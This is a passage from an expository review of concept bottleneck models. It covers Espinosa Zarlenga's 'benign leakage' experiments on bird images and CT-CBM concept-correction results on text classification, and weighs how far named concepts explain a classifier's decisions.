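Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If the list omits something the class depends on, a bottleneck without leakage cannot be accurate. He proposes a "benign" form of leakage, in which the extra information makes up for missing concepts but stays separate from the named ones. Correcting a named concept then still changes the prediction as expected. To encourage this, he adds a training penalty for errors that remain when the model receives the true value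 of every named concept.

He tested the idea on photographs of birds, using only 22 named concepts. A strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A bottleneck with 500 additional unnamed numbers identified 73.3%, and correcting its named concepts still improved the predictions. For each species, he compared the five most heavily weighted inputs in the two models, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starts had 4.5 of the five in common.

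This is good evidence that people can correct a model despite leakage, but weaker evidence that the named concepts explain its decisions. Hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the gain of almost 26 percentage points has to come from something other than the 22 named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but replies that the strict bottleneck also explains only part of the task and makes many more mistakes. That is a reasonable argument for someone choosing a model to use, but anyone who wants to know why a particular bird got its label would still need to know how much of the decision depended on the unnamed numbers.

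### What a bottleneck settles

In a strict bottleneck, the second stage receives only the concept scores, so the decision must pass through them. This removes the need to train a recovery network or to check whether the prediction head uses the concepts. Changing a concept score changes the classifier itself, so the result describes that classifier rather than a reconstruction. This resolves the main difficulty with the removal tests for HI-Concept.

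It does not settle whether the names are accurate. That depends on how well the scores match the concepts and whether they carry other information, both of which need testing on new texts. Letting people correct the concepts is one such test. In CT-CBM, correcting up to four concepts raised accuracy on AG News from 90.6% to 91.8% and on Movie Genre from 92.7% to 94.0%. These gains suggest that the second stage uses the concepts roughly as their names imply, but they are too small to rule out leakage.

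A bottleneck also cannot explain a model that is already in use. CT-CBM, which Bhan and colleagues describe as transforming an existing classifier, keeps the main network but makes its decisions with a new concept layer and a new final layer. As with the film-review concepts, similar accuracy does not guarantee the same decisions. The bottleneck and the original classifier could agree on as few as 81.6% of AG News articles, and Bhan and colleagues do not report the actual rate.
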